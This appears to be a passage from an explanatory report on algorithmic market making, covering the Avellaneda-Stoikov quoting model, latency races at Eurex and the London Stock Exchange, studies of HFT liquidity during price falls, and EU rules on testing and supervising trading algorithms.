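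| T − t | Time left, as a fraction of the session | 1 |
| k | How quickly trades dry up as a quote moves away from the mid-price | 1.5 |

The reservation price comes from how a trader values shares that she will hold until the end of the session. On average they will be worth what they are worth now, but she dislikes the uncertainty, so she values them at a discount. In the model the total discount is γq²σ²(T − t)/2. With the example values, that is $0.20 for one share, $0.80 for two and $1.80 for three.

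The market maker holds two shares. A third would add $100 of expected value and $1.00 of discount, so the firm would pay at most $99.00 for it. Selling one would remove $0.60 of discount, so the firm would accept as little as $99.40. The reservation price is halfway between these prices, at $99.20. A share is worth less to the firm than to the market because the firm already owns more than it would like.

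The 40-cent gap between $99.00 and $99.40 is the first term of the spread formula. Trading at those prices would compensate the firm for risk but earn it nothing more. The second term is its profit margin, about 65 cents on each side here. A wider margin earns more per trade but brings fewer trades, and *k* describes that trade-off. With *k* at 1.5, moving a quote a dollar further from the mid-price cuts the rate at which others trade against it by 78%.

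The total spread is $0.40 + $1.29 = $1.69, and the quotes are about $98.35 and $100.05. The ask is only 5 cents above the mid-price and the bid is $1.65 below it, so in the model the firm's next trade is about 11 times as likely to be a sale as a purchase. If it sells one share, *q* falls to 1 and both quotes rise by 40 cents on the next cycle.

These values are only illustrative. A market maker that quoted a $1.69 spread on a heavily traded $100 share would get almost no business, because its competitors quote spreads of a few cents or less.

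### When volatility doubles

Suppose the program's estimate of volatility rises from $2 to $4 and nothing else changes. The formulas use the square of volatility, so both risk terms quadruple.

| | σ = 2 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation price | $99.20 | $96.80 |
| Total spread | $1.69 | $2.89 |
| Bid | $98.35 | $95.35 |
| Ask | $100.05 | $98.25 |

The bid falls by $3, and at that distance the model's rate of purchases drops to about a ninetieth of its previous level, so the firm has in effect stopped buying.

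The ask is now $1.75 below the mid-price. If other traders are still bidding more than $98.25, the firm's sell order will trade on arrival, and the firm will be demanding liquidity instead of supplying it. A firm that held no shares would only widen its quotes, from $99.15 and $100.85 to $98.55 and $101.45, and would keep offering to trade on both sides at worse prices.

The program is working correctly, holding the firm's risk to the level that people chose in a market that has become riskier. But a faulty volatility estimate that jumped to 4 in a calm market would produce the same quotes. To tell the two cases apart, a supervisor would need to see the volatility estimate as well as the quotes, and have some independent idea of whether the estimate was right.

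### What people set and what the program measures

Of the inputs to the formulas, only γ is purely a human choice. People also choose the session length, and a clock then supplies *t*. The program takes *s* from the order book, counts *q* from its own trades, and estimates σ and *k* from recent data. Hummingbot, open-source trading software used mainly for cryptocurrencies, follows this division. Its *Guide to the Avellaneda & Stoikov Strategy* says that users can set γ themselves or let the software calculate it, and can set the session length, but that volatility is "not a trader-defined factor". The software also treats *k* as an indicator of order book density. According to Hummingbot, a denser book calls for a smaller spread.

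People still influence the measured inputs indirectly, for example by deciding how much price history goes into the volatility estimate. A program that uses only the last ten seconds will widen its quotes after meaningless price changes, while one that uses the last hour may keep quoting narrow spreads for some time after a crash has begun.

Avellaneda and Stoikov ran computer simulations that show how much the results depend on γ. They simulated 1,000 sessions for each value, with volatility at 2 and the firm starting with no shares. They compared their strategy with a "symmetric" one that used the same average spread but centred it on the mid-price however many shares the firm held.

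| γ | Average spread | Strategy | Average profit | Standard deviation of profit | Standard deviation of shares left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $1.35 | Inventory-based | 68.6 | 8.7 | 5.1 |
| | | Symmetric | 68.8 | 12.8 | 8.7 |
| 0.1 | $1.49 | Inventory-based | 65.0 | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| | | Symmetric | 68.4 | 12.7 | 8.4 |
| 1 | $3.02 | Inventory-based | 31.4 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| | | Symmetric | 44.0 | 11.0 | 5.1 |

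At a γ of 0.1, the firm gives up 5% of its average profit compared with the symmetric strategy, and its profits vary about half as much. At a γ of 1, it gives up 29%, and its average spread is twice as wide. There is no correct value of γ, because it expresses how much profit the owners would give up for steadier returns. Their choice also affects how much liquidity everyone else gets.

A supervisor who thought the program was too cautious when volatility doubled could lower γ, though she could not simply reset volatility to 2. Cutting γ from 0.1 to 0.025 would offset the fourfold rise in σ² and bring the quotes back to about $98.34 and $100.06, almost where they began. The price swings on the firm's two shares would still be twice as large as before, so she would be accepting more risk to keep the firm in the market.

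Avellaneda and Stoikov deliberately focus on inventory risk and set adverse selection aside. They assume constant volatility, free and continuous quote updates, and a dealer with no opinion about which way the price will move. Their spread formula also rests on an approximation. They offer a version with no closing time, which replaces the session clock with a parameter that acts as an upper bound on the firm's position, and someone has to choose that parameter too.

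Capponi and colleagues instead assume that the number of orders filled in each period responds to the firm's quotes by a random amount. In their model, this randomness weakens the firm's motive to manage its inventory, so the basic result, that a market maker shifts its prices to shed unwanted shares, is stronger when customers are more predictable. Real firms probably use many more inputs than any of these models include. The models are more reliable on which way each input moves the quotes than on the exact prices.

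### Network, hardware and decision latency

A market maker with perfect formulas would still lose money if it updated its quotes too slowly. Three kinds of delay separate an event from the program's response. Network latency is the time a signal spends travelling. Hardware latency is the time switches, network cards and exchange computers take to pass on messages. Decision latency is the time the firm's program takes to turn data into an order.

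Distance sets a minimum for network latency. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) gives a delay of 1.75 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) for 0.35 metres of cable, or about 5 microseconds per kilometre. Chicago is almost 15,000 km from Sydney, so a signal would take about 75 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) even in a perfectly straight cable, while light in open air would take about 50. According to Finance News Network's *High-Frequency Traders Chase Speed of Light*, a Sydney firm called Nine Mile Financial is working on bouncing signals off the ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere, to get closer to the speed of light in air. Other firms use microwave links and trans-oceanic fibre.

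Firms with servers inside the exchange's data centre can do almost nothing more to shorten the distance their signals travel. Deutsche Börse, which owns the derivatives exchange Eurex, keeps its customers' cable lengths within 0.35 metres of one another so that no firm gains from a shorter cable.

At Eurex, the exchange's own equipment accounts for nearly all the remaining delay. In early 2025, Deutsche Börse measured the time between a market-data packet passing one point on its network and a trader's response passing another. The exchange's infrastructure alone took at least 2,787 nanoseconds. For the most active products, about ten firms responded in under 2,830 nanoseconds, so their own systems added less than 43 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel about 13 metres.

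The fastest firms begin sending a response when the first bit of a data packet arrives, which can be up to 100 nanoseconds before the packet's price and quantity. They read the rest of the packet while their message is on its way. If the news turns out not to matter, they change the message's destination to an address where the exchange's switches discard it. Deutsche Börse calls this practice speculative triggering, and Eurex created the discard address in 2020 to keep the useless messages out of its trading system. Because there is no time to read a message and then think about it, a person or a slower program must have decided beforehand which kinds of news deserve a response.

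Traders disagree about how far this practice should go. Mosaic Finance took a complaint about a form of it to a court in Wiesbaden, which rejected the case on procedural grounds. Mosaic, as a party to the dispute, claims that the fastest reaction times at Eurex fell from 20 nanoseconds to 2 in three years, according to the consultancy Celent. Eurex maintained that the practice complied with its rules as long as its monitoring raised no alarm. It then announced a rule change for April 2026 that amounts to a ban, according to sources cited in Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*.

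A full quoting decision takes longer than these triggers because the program must also update its estimates. But the two formulas need only a few multiplications and a logarithm, which a modern processor can do in well under a microsecond. The slowest part may be the wait in the exchange's queue. Eurex's matching engine typically handles about 300 messages per millisecond, while its gateways can receive thousands. If 300 messages arrive together, the last one waits about a millisecond, more than 300 times as long as the fastest firms take to respond. During such a burst, a market maker's request to cancel an old quote may wait behind other firms' attempts to trade against that quote.

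### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Aquilina and colleagues measured how often this happens. Ordinary order-book data include successful orders and cancellations but not the failed attempts of traders who lost a race. Britain's FCA, where two of the three researchers worked, used its legal powers to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest listed companies, the FTSE 350. After dropping one faulty day, the researchers had about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days between August and October 2015. A single clock at the outer edge of the exchange's network stamped each message to within a microsecond.

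They counted a race when all of these conditions held:

- At least two participants acted on the same stock, at the same price and on the same side of the book.
- At least one of them tried to trade against the waiting orders, while the rest tried either to trade or to cancel.
- At least one attempt succeeded and at least one failed.
- The messages came so close together that the later participant could not have been responding to the earlier one.

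To apply the last condition, the researchers added the time the exchange took to process the earlier message, typically about 150 microseconds, to the shortest reaction time they could find for any trader, 29 microseconds. They capped the total at 500 microseconds.

The average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The gap between the first success and the first failure was most often 5 to 10 microseconds, with a median of 46 and a mean of 79. In about 4% of races, the loser had arrived first, but small random delays inside the exchange reversed the order.

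Races took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day for the average FTSE 100 stock but accounted for about 22% of the index's trading volume. Allowing up to 3 milliseconds between messages raised the share to 44%, but a window that long probably also includes traders who were responding to one another.

Market makers lost about 90% of these races, with someone trading against their waiting order before they could cancel it. Six firms won 82% of the races. They took 80% of the liquidity traded in races but supplied only 42% of it, which means that much of the activity was the fastest firms trading against slower firms' old quotes.

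An average race was worth only about £2, and roughly a fifth of races lost money for whoever traded, judging by prices one second later. But the researchers estimate that races together cost investors 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the volume traded outside races. On a £10,000 trade, that is 53 pence out of a total trading cost of about £3. They conclude that ending the races would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%. They put the profits at stake each year at about £60 million in British shares and $5 billion in shares worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion for the worldwide figure.

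The British figures are more reliable than the global one, which is extrapolated from nine weeks on one exchange. The speed measurements are also a decade old. Eurex is a different exchange and measures at different points, but its current figures suggest that the same contests now take less time.

### Why firms keep racing

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race for speed on the design of exchanges. Because the matching engine handles messages one at a time, one firm must come first and collect the profit, even if every firm sees the same public news at the same instant.

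As an invented example, suppose that a market maker quotes one share at a time and that 20 ordinary customers trade with it between one piece of news and the next. It earns half the spread, *h* cents, from each of them. The news then moves the share's value by 10 cents. If the market maker is too slow to update its quote, someone trades at the old price, and it loses 10 − *h* cents. A market maker that is always too slow breaks even when 20*h* = 10 − *h*, which makes *h* about 0.48 cents.

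If five equally fast firms compete, one posts the quotes and the other four try to trade against them when news arrives. Each firm's message has a one-in-five chance of being handled first. At the same half-spread, the quoting firm collects about 9.52 cents from customers and loses that amount four times in five, which leaves it 1.90 cents on average. Each of the other four wins 9.52 cents one time in five, which also averages 1.90 cents. No firm gains by switching roles, and all five firms' profits come from the customers.

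A firm that buys a slightly faster connection will win almost every race until the others match it. After that, each firm again has a one-in-five chance, but has also paid for the connection. A firm that doesn't upgrade earns nothing from the races. Each purchase makes sense for the firm, but customers gain little when prices adjust a few microseconds sooner.

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges hold auctions at short intervals, such as every tenth of a second, and execute all the trades in each one at a single price. A firm 5 microseconds slower than its rivals would then usually be in the same auction as them. Firms that spotted an outdated quote would have to compete on price, which would push the price toward the share's new value.

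It is harder to settle whether the whole business is wasteful. Budish helped to write both the proposal and the London study, so some of the best evidence for the problem comes from an advocate of one solution. The London data support his main claim, since they record the failed attempts that the theory predicts. But speed also lets market makers cancel old quotes in time, and so quote narrower spreads. According to Finance News Network, Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studies these firms, told Bloomberg that the ones that fill order books are widely considered good for markets. He added that their competition with firms that take liquidity makes the business an arms race. Ibikunle and colleagues find the corresponding pattern in American stocks, where HFT firms supply less liquidity when there are more chances to trade against old quotes.

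### Human reaction times

In laboratory tests, people waiting for a light to come on press a button roughly a quarter of a second after it does. A supervisor can do about this well at best, when she knows what to expect and has only one response to make. There is no comparable standard figure for diagnosing a fault, because the time depends on what has gone wrong and what her screens show. The table assumes 10 seconds and one minute, and its numbers scale in proportion to these times.

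| Machine cycle | Seeing a light (0.25 s) | Diagnosis in 10 s | Diagnosis in 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest firms at Eurex, 2025 (2.83 microseconds) | 88,000 | 3.5 million | 21 million |
| London, 2015: exchange processing plus fastest reaction (179 microseconds) | 1,400 | 56,000 | 335,000 |

These figures are upper limits, because a program can react 88,000 times in a quarter of a second only if that many events occur. The London data contain about 150,000 messages per stock per day, including the exchange's replies, or about five a second on average. A supervisor overseeing one typical stock would miss about 300 messages while she spent a minute diagnosing a problem. But the messages come in bursts, and she could not respond within a burst. If she oversaw every stock in the FTSE 100, about 106 races would begin and end in that minute.

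She can still notice slower changes, such as a position that has been growing for 20 seconds or a volatility estimate that has doubled while the market looks calm. If she then changes γ, the program can use the new value within microseconds. If she tells it to cancel everything, her cancellations join the same queue as every other message, and during a burst of messages they may reach the matching engine after the trades she wanted to prevent.

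## Whether the liquidity stays when prices fall

A market-making program that follows the Avellaneda and Stoikov formulas pulls back its quotes when volatility jumps, because the people who set its risk aversion want to limit the firm's losses. If many programs do this at once, an investor who has to sell in a falling market will find few buyers. A single crash day can't show how often this happens, so the most useful evidence comes from researchers who collected many sudden price moves and checked who was buying and selling in each.

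### Ten-second moves on Nasdaq

*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) has by far the largest collection of such movements. *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (2017), by co-author Sokolov, reprints the version the journal accepted, with full tables.

The study used Nasdaq records that label HFT firms, for the 40 largest stocks in 2008 and 2009, and divided the trading days into 45.2 million ten-second intervals. It removed the part of each price change predictable from recent returns and kept the most extreme 0.1% of what remained. These 45,200 moves averaged 0.48%, about 17 times an ordinary ten-second change. Two-thirds of them came in September to November 2008. The sample includes both rises and falls because HFT firms behaved similarly in both.

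In an average move, HFT firms demanded a net 2,296 shares of liquidity in the direction of the price change and supplied a net 2,539 against it. If the stock was falling, they sold a net 2,296 shares to waiting buyers and bought a net 2,539 from impatient sellers. They bought 243 more shares than they sold, which is under 2% of the 15,361 shares traded in an average move.

That small average combines two opposite patterns, depending on how many of the 40 stocks made an extreme move in the same ten seconds.

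| Stocks moving at once | Number of moves | HFT firms' net trading per stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,402 | Supplied 1,296 shares |
| 2 | 7,326 | Supplied 55 (statistically no different from zero) |
| 3 | 4,353 | Demanded 389 |
| 5 | 2,210 | Demanded 288 |
| 10 | 690 | Demanded 796 |
| 11 or more | 3,584 | Demanded 1,684 |

Joint moves, which involved two or more stocks, made up 57% of the sample, and in them HFT firms demanded an average of 549 shares per stock. HFT firms supplied liquidity on average across the whole sample only because they supplied so much in the single-stock moves. If single-stock moves had made up less than about 30% of the sample instead of 43%, HFT firms would have demanded liquidity on average.

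HFT firms supplied more liquidity in larger extreme price moves, with a net 116 shares in the smallest quarter of the moves and 546 in the largest. They supplied less when the moves repeated. In a stock's first extreme move of the day they supplied 717 shares, but by the fifth in the same direction their net supply was no longer distinguishable from zero.

HFT firms usually trade in the direction of price changes. Sokolov found that they did so less than usual in extreme moves of a given size, even when several stocks moved together. He found no sign that they triggered the moves, and in the ten seconds before an extreme move they traded slightly against it.

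### Why several falling stocks are different

One explanation is that holding many stocks is riskier when they fall together. Suppose a firm buys shares in ten falling stocks, and each position would typically gain or lose $1,000 over the next few minutes. If the stocks move independently, gains and losses partly cancel, and the typical swing on all ten together is about $3,160. If they move in step, it is $10,000, and the firm would have to cut every position by about two-thirds to bring the swing back to $3,160.

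Sokolov's estimates fit this account. He estimated how much HFT firms as a group would lose on the shares they had just accumulated if prices made a one-in-a-hundred move against them in the next ten seconds. The estimated loss was $287 in ordinary intervals, $936 when one stock made an extreme move, and over $5,000 when more than ten did. He had no data on any firm's capital or full position, so the increase is more informative than the dollar amounts. As more stocks made extreme moves, the firms supplied and demanded less liquidity per stock, but supply shrank faster. He infers that risk controls restrict the firms' liquidity-supplying strategies more than their liquidity-demanding ones. If so, people at the firms intended some of the withdrawal when they set the limits.

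Another explanation is adverse selection. When one stock falls alone, the cause may be a fund selling a large holding, in which case the price will probably recover and buying is profitable. When a dozen stocks fall together, sellers are more likely to be responding to news that the market maker has not yet understood. Both explanations predict the same trades, so it is hard to tell them apart from trading records alone.

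### Slower falls in Paris

The firms in the Nasdaq study had no duty to stay in the market. Bellia and colleagues examined designated market makers, which were under contract with the exchange, in 37 large French stocks in 2013. They also studied a different kind of event, a persistent price fall lasting minutes, which they detected with a "drift burst" test.

The test compares a price's trend with its normal fluctuations. In simplified form, it divides the sum of recent price changes by the square root of the sum of their squares. Here are three invented five-minute periods, each with 30 ten-second price changes.

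| Price changes | Total change | Largest ten-second change | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 falls of 1 cent | −30 cents | 1 cent | −5.5 |
| One fall of 30 cents, then nothing | −30 cents | 30 cents | −1.0 |
| 20 falls and 10 rises of 1 cent | −10 cents | 1 cent | −1.8 |

Only the steady fall produces a large negative value. The full version of the statistic gives recent trades more weight, measures the trend over about 5 minutes and the fluctuations over about 25 minutes, and repeats the calculation every second. Bellia and colleagues recorded a fall when the statistic dropped below about −4.9, which ordinary random price changes almost never produce.

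A rule based on ten-second changes would pick out the sudden 30-cent fall and miss the steady one. For example, one day in the summer of 2013, shares in the engineering company Technip lost 2.35% in 15 minutes around noon, but the day's largest ten-second fall came earlier, in a volatile period that left the price almost unchanged. Of the 148 falls that the drift-burst test found, only 39 also met the simplest version of the ten-second rule. The two studies therefore describe mostly different events, which makes their agreement more convincing.

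The 148 falls averaged 1.35% over nine and a half minutes. Bellia and colleagues class 121 of them as isolated, with no more than four stocks falling at once. The other 27 were joint falls, involving 14 stocks on April 17 and 13 on September 3.

### What the contract required

In return for lower fees, each designated market maker in Paris agreed to:

- quote on both sides of the market for at least 95% of the continuous trading session, at any price;
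- show at least €5,000 at the best price;
- be at the best price at least 10% of the time in each stock.

In June 2013 the exchange added a target of being at the best price 25% of the time, averaged over a basket of stocks and a month. It also added minimum percentages of trading volume to be supplied through waiting orders.

A trader without a contract paid 0.55 basis points on every trade. A designated market maker that met the terms of its contract paid as little as 0.30 basis points when it demanded liquidity and received about 0.20 when it supplied liquidity. On €1 million of liquidity supplied, it received about €20 instead of paying €55. It could also avoid France's tax on high-frequency trading.

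The contract gave firms ample room to withdraw when prices fell. The continuous session lasted eight and a half hours, so the 95% rule let a firm stop quoting for about 25 minutes a day, more than twice the length of an average fall. A firm could also keep quoting but move its bid far below the market, since the rule set no price. The terms didn't stop it from selling to other buyers while its own bid was too low to trade. The exchange paid nothing extra for staying during a fall, and in the program's first version it ended a contract only after about two months of poor performance.

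### What the designated market makers did

Bellia and colleagues split each fall into three equal stages and measured each group's net purchases in ten-second intervals. The table gives their regression estimates in standard deviations of each group's usual net purchases, so +0.29 means buying somewhat more than normal and a negative number means selling.

| Group | Isolated falls: early | Middle | Late | Joint falls: early | Middle | Late |
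|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market makers at banks | +0.29 | +0.18 | +0.23 | +0.01 | −0.16 | −0.37 |
| Market makers at specialist HFT firms | +0.08 | −0.03 | +0.02 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.09 |
| Traders outside HFT | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.18 | +0.47 | +0.54 |

When one stock fell alone, the banks' market makers bought throughout. When several stocks fell together, they were close to neutral at first but were selling by the late stage, just before the price reached its low. The specialist firms bought or sold little on balance in either case, except for clear net selling in the middle of the joint falls. The finding that designated market makers sell when several stocks fall therefore mostly reflects the banks' trading. Slower traders did the buying in the joint falls.

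Market makers earn little for buying when prices fall. The banks' market makers, as a group, lost an average of about €2,800 in an isolated fall and roughly nothing in a joint one. The whole group's rebates came to about €25 per fall, or around €100 including the fees they avoided. Ordinary days paid for the losses, since designated market makers as a group made about €19 million before fees in 2013. But a firm that can keep its contract without buying into a widespread fall has little reason to buy.

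Whether heavy selling becomes a crash also seems to depend on slower traders. Bellia and colleagues looked at periods when selling was as heavy as in the 148 falls but no drift burst occurred. In these periods, traders outside HFT had put in far more money, while the designated market makers were often selling even then.

The evidence on joint falls is limited, however, because all 27 come from two days and so amount to roughly two observations of a market-wide fall. On one of the days the French government had announced austerity measures, while the researchers know of no major news on the other. The Nasdaq sample has many more joint moves, but most of its extreme moves come from three months of one financial crisis.

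### When market makers retreat together

Suppose five firms make a market in a stock and each withdraws on one day in 20. If their decisions are unrelated, all five will withdraw on the same day about once in 3.2 million days. If they respond to the same signals in the same way, it will happen once in 20 days. The more closely their decisions are linked, the less a market can rely on having several market makers.

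Anand and Venkataraman (2016), in *Market conditions, fragility, and the economics of market making*, used Toronto Stock Exchange records that identify the traders. They found that market makers scale back together when conditions turn against them, both within a stock and across stocks. This held even for large stocks and very active market makers. Volatility alone did not trigger the pullback, since market makers took part more and earned more when a stock was volatile. That fits the Nasdaq finding that HFT firms supplied more liquidity in larger moves. A 2012 draft of the paper adds that the designated market maker softened the effect when the others withdrew together. The Paris result is less favorable, but both may be right because contracts differ between exchanges.

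Withdrawal by market makers may be only part of the problem. Normally, a shortage of liquidity corrects itself, because trading becomes more expensive, which discourages people from trading and attracts more suppliers of liquidity. Cespa and Vives (2026) built a model in *Market opacity and fragility* to explain why this sometimes fails and investors rush to sell just as selling becomes most expensive.

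Their model has two rounds of trading. In the first, one group of investors must adjust its holdings, and dealers with a limited appetite for risk take the other side. In the second, a new group arrives that also needs to trade. If the new investors can see that earlier selling has pushed the price down, some will buy and so supply liquidity. If they can't see the earlier orders, they may sell too. The price then becomes riskier for everyone, and only the dealers are left to absorb the imbalance.

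When order flow is opaque enough, a rise in the cost of trading can lead to further rises, and the same market can settle into either a liquid or an illiquid state. A modest shock, such as a cyberattack that removes a few of the dealers who are always present, can tip it from one to the other. Losing the same dealers does much less harm when order flow is visible. Cespa and Vives find that more transparency and more dealers who are always present raise total welfare, although the dealers may be worse off.

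Bellia and colleagues found that slower traders kept heavy selling in Paris from turning into a crash. This is consistent with this model, in which outside investors are an important source of liquidity. But the study did not measure how much of the order flow the slower traders could see, so it does not test the model.

### Crises that last for weeks

Ibikunle and colleagues conclude, more reassuringly, that the liquidity HFT firms supply is resilient in long crises such as COVID-19, and that fragility in brief episodes need not carry over to them. They used a model to estimate the daily shares of liquidity that HFT firms supplied and demanded in US stocks. Over 2010–2023, a one-standard-deviation rise in the supply share was associated with 28% lower spreads, and the same rise in the demand share with 38% higher spreads. When spreads widened sharply across the market during COVID-19, the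 link between HFT supply and lower spreads strengthened by 28%, while the link for HFT demand did not change.

HFT firms can supply a larger percentage of liquidity in a crisis but a smaller amount. If they offered 200 of the 1,000 shares in a book before a crisis and 150 of 500 during it, their percentage would rise from 20% to 30%, but an investor would find a quarter fewer HFT shares to trade against. A stronger link between HFT and low spreads does not show how much liquidity HFT firms supplied in total.

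The other reason is that spreads and HFT affect each other. To deal with this, the researchers used each stock's earlier price as an instrument, meaning a variable that should affect spreads only by changing HFT. But a share's price can affect its percentage spread directly, because the usual minimum price step of one cent is 0.1% of a $10 share and 0.01% of a $100 share. They also used the same instrument for both supply and demand. The 28% and 38% are therefore best treated as two estimates of one relationship between share prices and spreads, so neither is independent evidence for the other. Ibikunle and colleagues put more weight on the direction and relative size of the estimates than on their exact values.

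US government bonds went through a shorter crisis in April 2025, after the White House announced higher tariffs than investors had expected. *Treasury Market Liquidity Since April 2025* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, tracks the episode using BrokerTec data on newly issued two-, five- and ten-year notes. Within about two days of the evening of April 6, the ten-year yield rose from about 3.9% to 4.5%. Spreads widened, though much less than in March 2020. The quantity available at the best prices fell to its lowest since the regional bank failures of March 2023, and a trade of a given size moved prices further.

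Liquidity improved quickly after April 9, when the president postponed most of the new tariffs, and by early 2026 it was at its best since 2021. HFT firms were already major traders on BrokerTec in 2012, so some of them were probably among those that pulled back and returned. The data do not identify traders, so we can't tell whether banks or HFT firms pulled back first, or whose return restored liquidity.

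### How the time window changes the answer

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same trading by measuring it over different lengths of time. Suppose an HFT firm sells 100 shares in the first two seconds of a fall and buys 150 in the next eight. It made the fall worse over the first two seconds but supplied 50 shares of liquidity over the full ten. If it sells those 50 shares an hour later, its net trading for the day is zero, so a daily measure would show neither effect.

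Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied 74 Nasdaq stocks between 2008 and 2010 and found that, in price moves lasting 1.5 seconds, HFT firms made the crash significantly worse and slower traders helped the price recover. This contradicts the ten-second result of Brogaard and colleagues. Sokolov had examined the ten-second moves second by second and found no point at which HFT firms switched to taking more liquidity than they supplied, although he allows that they might do so for a few thousandths of a second at the start. The disagreement may come partly from which moves each team selected, since a fall that is extreme over 1.5 seconds need not be extreme over ten.

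Measurements over longer periods hide short failures of liquidity. If the depth of an order book fell by 90% for ten minutes and was normal for the rest of an eight-and-a-half-hour day, its daily average would drop by less than 2%. The New York Fed's charts show five-day averages, and Ibikunle and colleagues use daily data, so neither would reveal a gap like those in Paris. HFT firms could therefore be dependable over a month and still be absent for the ten minutes when an investor has to sell. The monthly record should matter more to a pension fund that can spread its sale over a week, but someone whose lender is forcing a sale at noon depends on the liquidity available in those ten minutes.

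### What trading records cannot settle

The studies of extreme moves have a selection problem because they include only moments when the price moved a long way, and so leave out every occasion on which HFT firms bought enough to prevent such a move. If market makers prevented nine potential crashes and failed to prevent one, only the failure would enter the sample. The comparison with heavy selling in Paris that caused no crash reduces this problem, but the researchers still picked those moments because the selling was extreme.

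No one can observe the same fall without HFT firms in it. When they supplied a net 1,296 shares in a single-stock move, other traders might have supplied liquidity instead if HFT firms had been absent, perhaps at a worse price. When HFT firms demanded liquidity as several stocks moved together, they might only have brought forward a fall that news would have caused anyway. In that case, they made prices accurate sooner, at the expense of whoever was still bidding at the old prices.

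The Nasdaq data are also incomplete. They cover 30–40% of trading in the sample stocks, so a firm could have bought on Nasdaq while selling on another exchange, although Sokolov thinks this unlikely. The data combine HFT firms into one group, which hides a firm's exit if another firm took its place. They also show only trades, so a market maker that cancelled its bids looks the same as one that left its bids in place but had none filled.

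An exchange could learn more than these records show, because it writes the market makers' contracts. Bellia and colleagues suggest changing how exchanges pay designated market makers. An exchange could pay a higher rebate during sharp price falls for a randomly chosen half of its stocks, then compare liquidity in the two halves the next time many stocks fall together.

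## What people decide and how they watch the systems

An exchange can pay market makers to stay in a falling market, but people at each trading firm decide how its program will respond, and they make most of those decisions long before prices fall. The table sorts their jobs by how much time they have for each.

| Time available | What people decide | What EU rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks or months | How the program works, and whether it passes its tests | Written test methods, and a test system separate from live trading |
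| Days | Whether to release it, in which markets and with what limits | Sign-off by someone whom senior management has chosen |
| Minutes | Whether to change a parameter or leave the program alone | Monitoring by the trader in charge and by independent risk staff |
| Seconds | Whether to cancel orders or shut the program down | An alert within five seconds, and a way to cancel every waiting order |

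The times are approximate, and only the five-second figure comes from the rules. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, sets out these duties. It supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, which took effect in 2018. Britain has kept RTS 6 since leaving the EU.

### Design and testing

Firms must test any order-sending program before releasing or substantially updating it. Programs whose orders people execute by hand are exempt. Conformance tests check that the program reads the exchange's data correctly and interacts with the exchange's matching engine as intended. Firms must also check, on a system separate from live trading, that the program does nothing unintended, does not contribute to disorderly markets, works effectively under stress, and has an off switch.

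RTS 6 does not define "effectively", so the people who write the test decide what counts as a pass. In the worked example of the Avellaneda and Stoikov formulas, the program almost stopped buying when volatility doubled. The firm could count that as a pass because the program kept risk at the level its owners had chosen, but an investor trying to sell would call it a failure.

The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), examined ten proprietary trading firms. Some tested their programs on invented scenarios, others on past periods of market stress, and some on both. The more careful firms added new data soon after each crisis. At other firms, the simulations were too simple or covered too few scenarios, and firms that used another company's algorithms relied on that company's tests. Practice varied between firms, but the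 FCA gives no counts, so it is unclear how common the weaknesses are.

Even a careful replay of past market data leaves out how other traders would have reacted to a program's orders. If a program sells 1,500 shares into a recorded order book, the prices that follow are still the ones recorded when nobody sold those shares, so the replay cannot show whether the sale would have caused other programs to sell too.

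Firms partly make up for this by starting small. Before they release a program, RTS 6 requires them to set limits on the number of instruments and venues, the price, value and number of orders, and the size of positions. The FCA found firms sending small pilot trades and examining each one closely. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, drew on 189 interviews at 141 institutions and found that firms usually tested strategies on past data and then scaled them up gradually. But firms may learn little from a small pilot in current market conditions about how the program would behave at full size in a crash.

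### Approval and changes

Someone chosen by senior management must authorise each release or substantial update of a trading algorithm. For each material change, the firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. At many of the FCA's ten firms, several departments had to approve a new algorithm, and many firms reviewed an established algorithm as if it were new when it entered another market. Other firms had out-of-date policies, had not written down what counted as a material change, or gave the board no information about releases.

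The definition of a material change determines when people look at the program again. In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter a program's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Its examples include new pricing logic, a new market, a different data feed and a changed alert threshold. ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

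Suppose a firm retests its market-making program only when someone changes γ, the risk-aversion setting, by at least 10%. Ten 9% increases in a row would multiply γ by about 2.4 without triggering a test. With the example values used earlier, the spread would grow from $1.69 to $2.18.

The definition of a strategy is another weak point. ESMA is concerned that firms may treat many instruments and venues as one strategy, or claim to have thousands of strategies. A single approval could then cover programs that behave very differently, or there could be too many strategies for anyone to review carefully. ESMA now defines a strategy as decision logic that pursues a defined objective, such as market making, and produces trading that a supervisor can observe and distinguish from other strategies.

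A firm that buys or rents an algorithm remains fully responsible for it. ESMA expects the contract to give the firm access to test records and the power to suspend trading without the provider's consent. The FCA found that some firms did not understand well how the outside algorithms they used were developed.

ESMA also holds the executing firm responsible when one company's algorithm generates an order and another company executes it. The law firm CMS, in its *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, says it is unclear how this would work in practice. ESMA's briefing is not binding, but CMS advises firms to read it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

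### Watching the program trade

Whenever a firm is sending orders, it must monitor its algorithmic trading in real time for signs of disorder. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and risk staff do this monitoring. The risk staff do not report to that trader and have the authority to challenge decisions. ESMA says that the head of a trading desk is not independent enough to fill the risk role, and that the IT department cannot fill it either because it lacks the powers and procedures to challenge a trader. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach the people on duty at all times.

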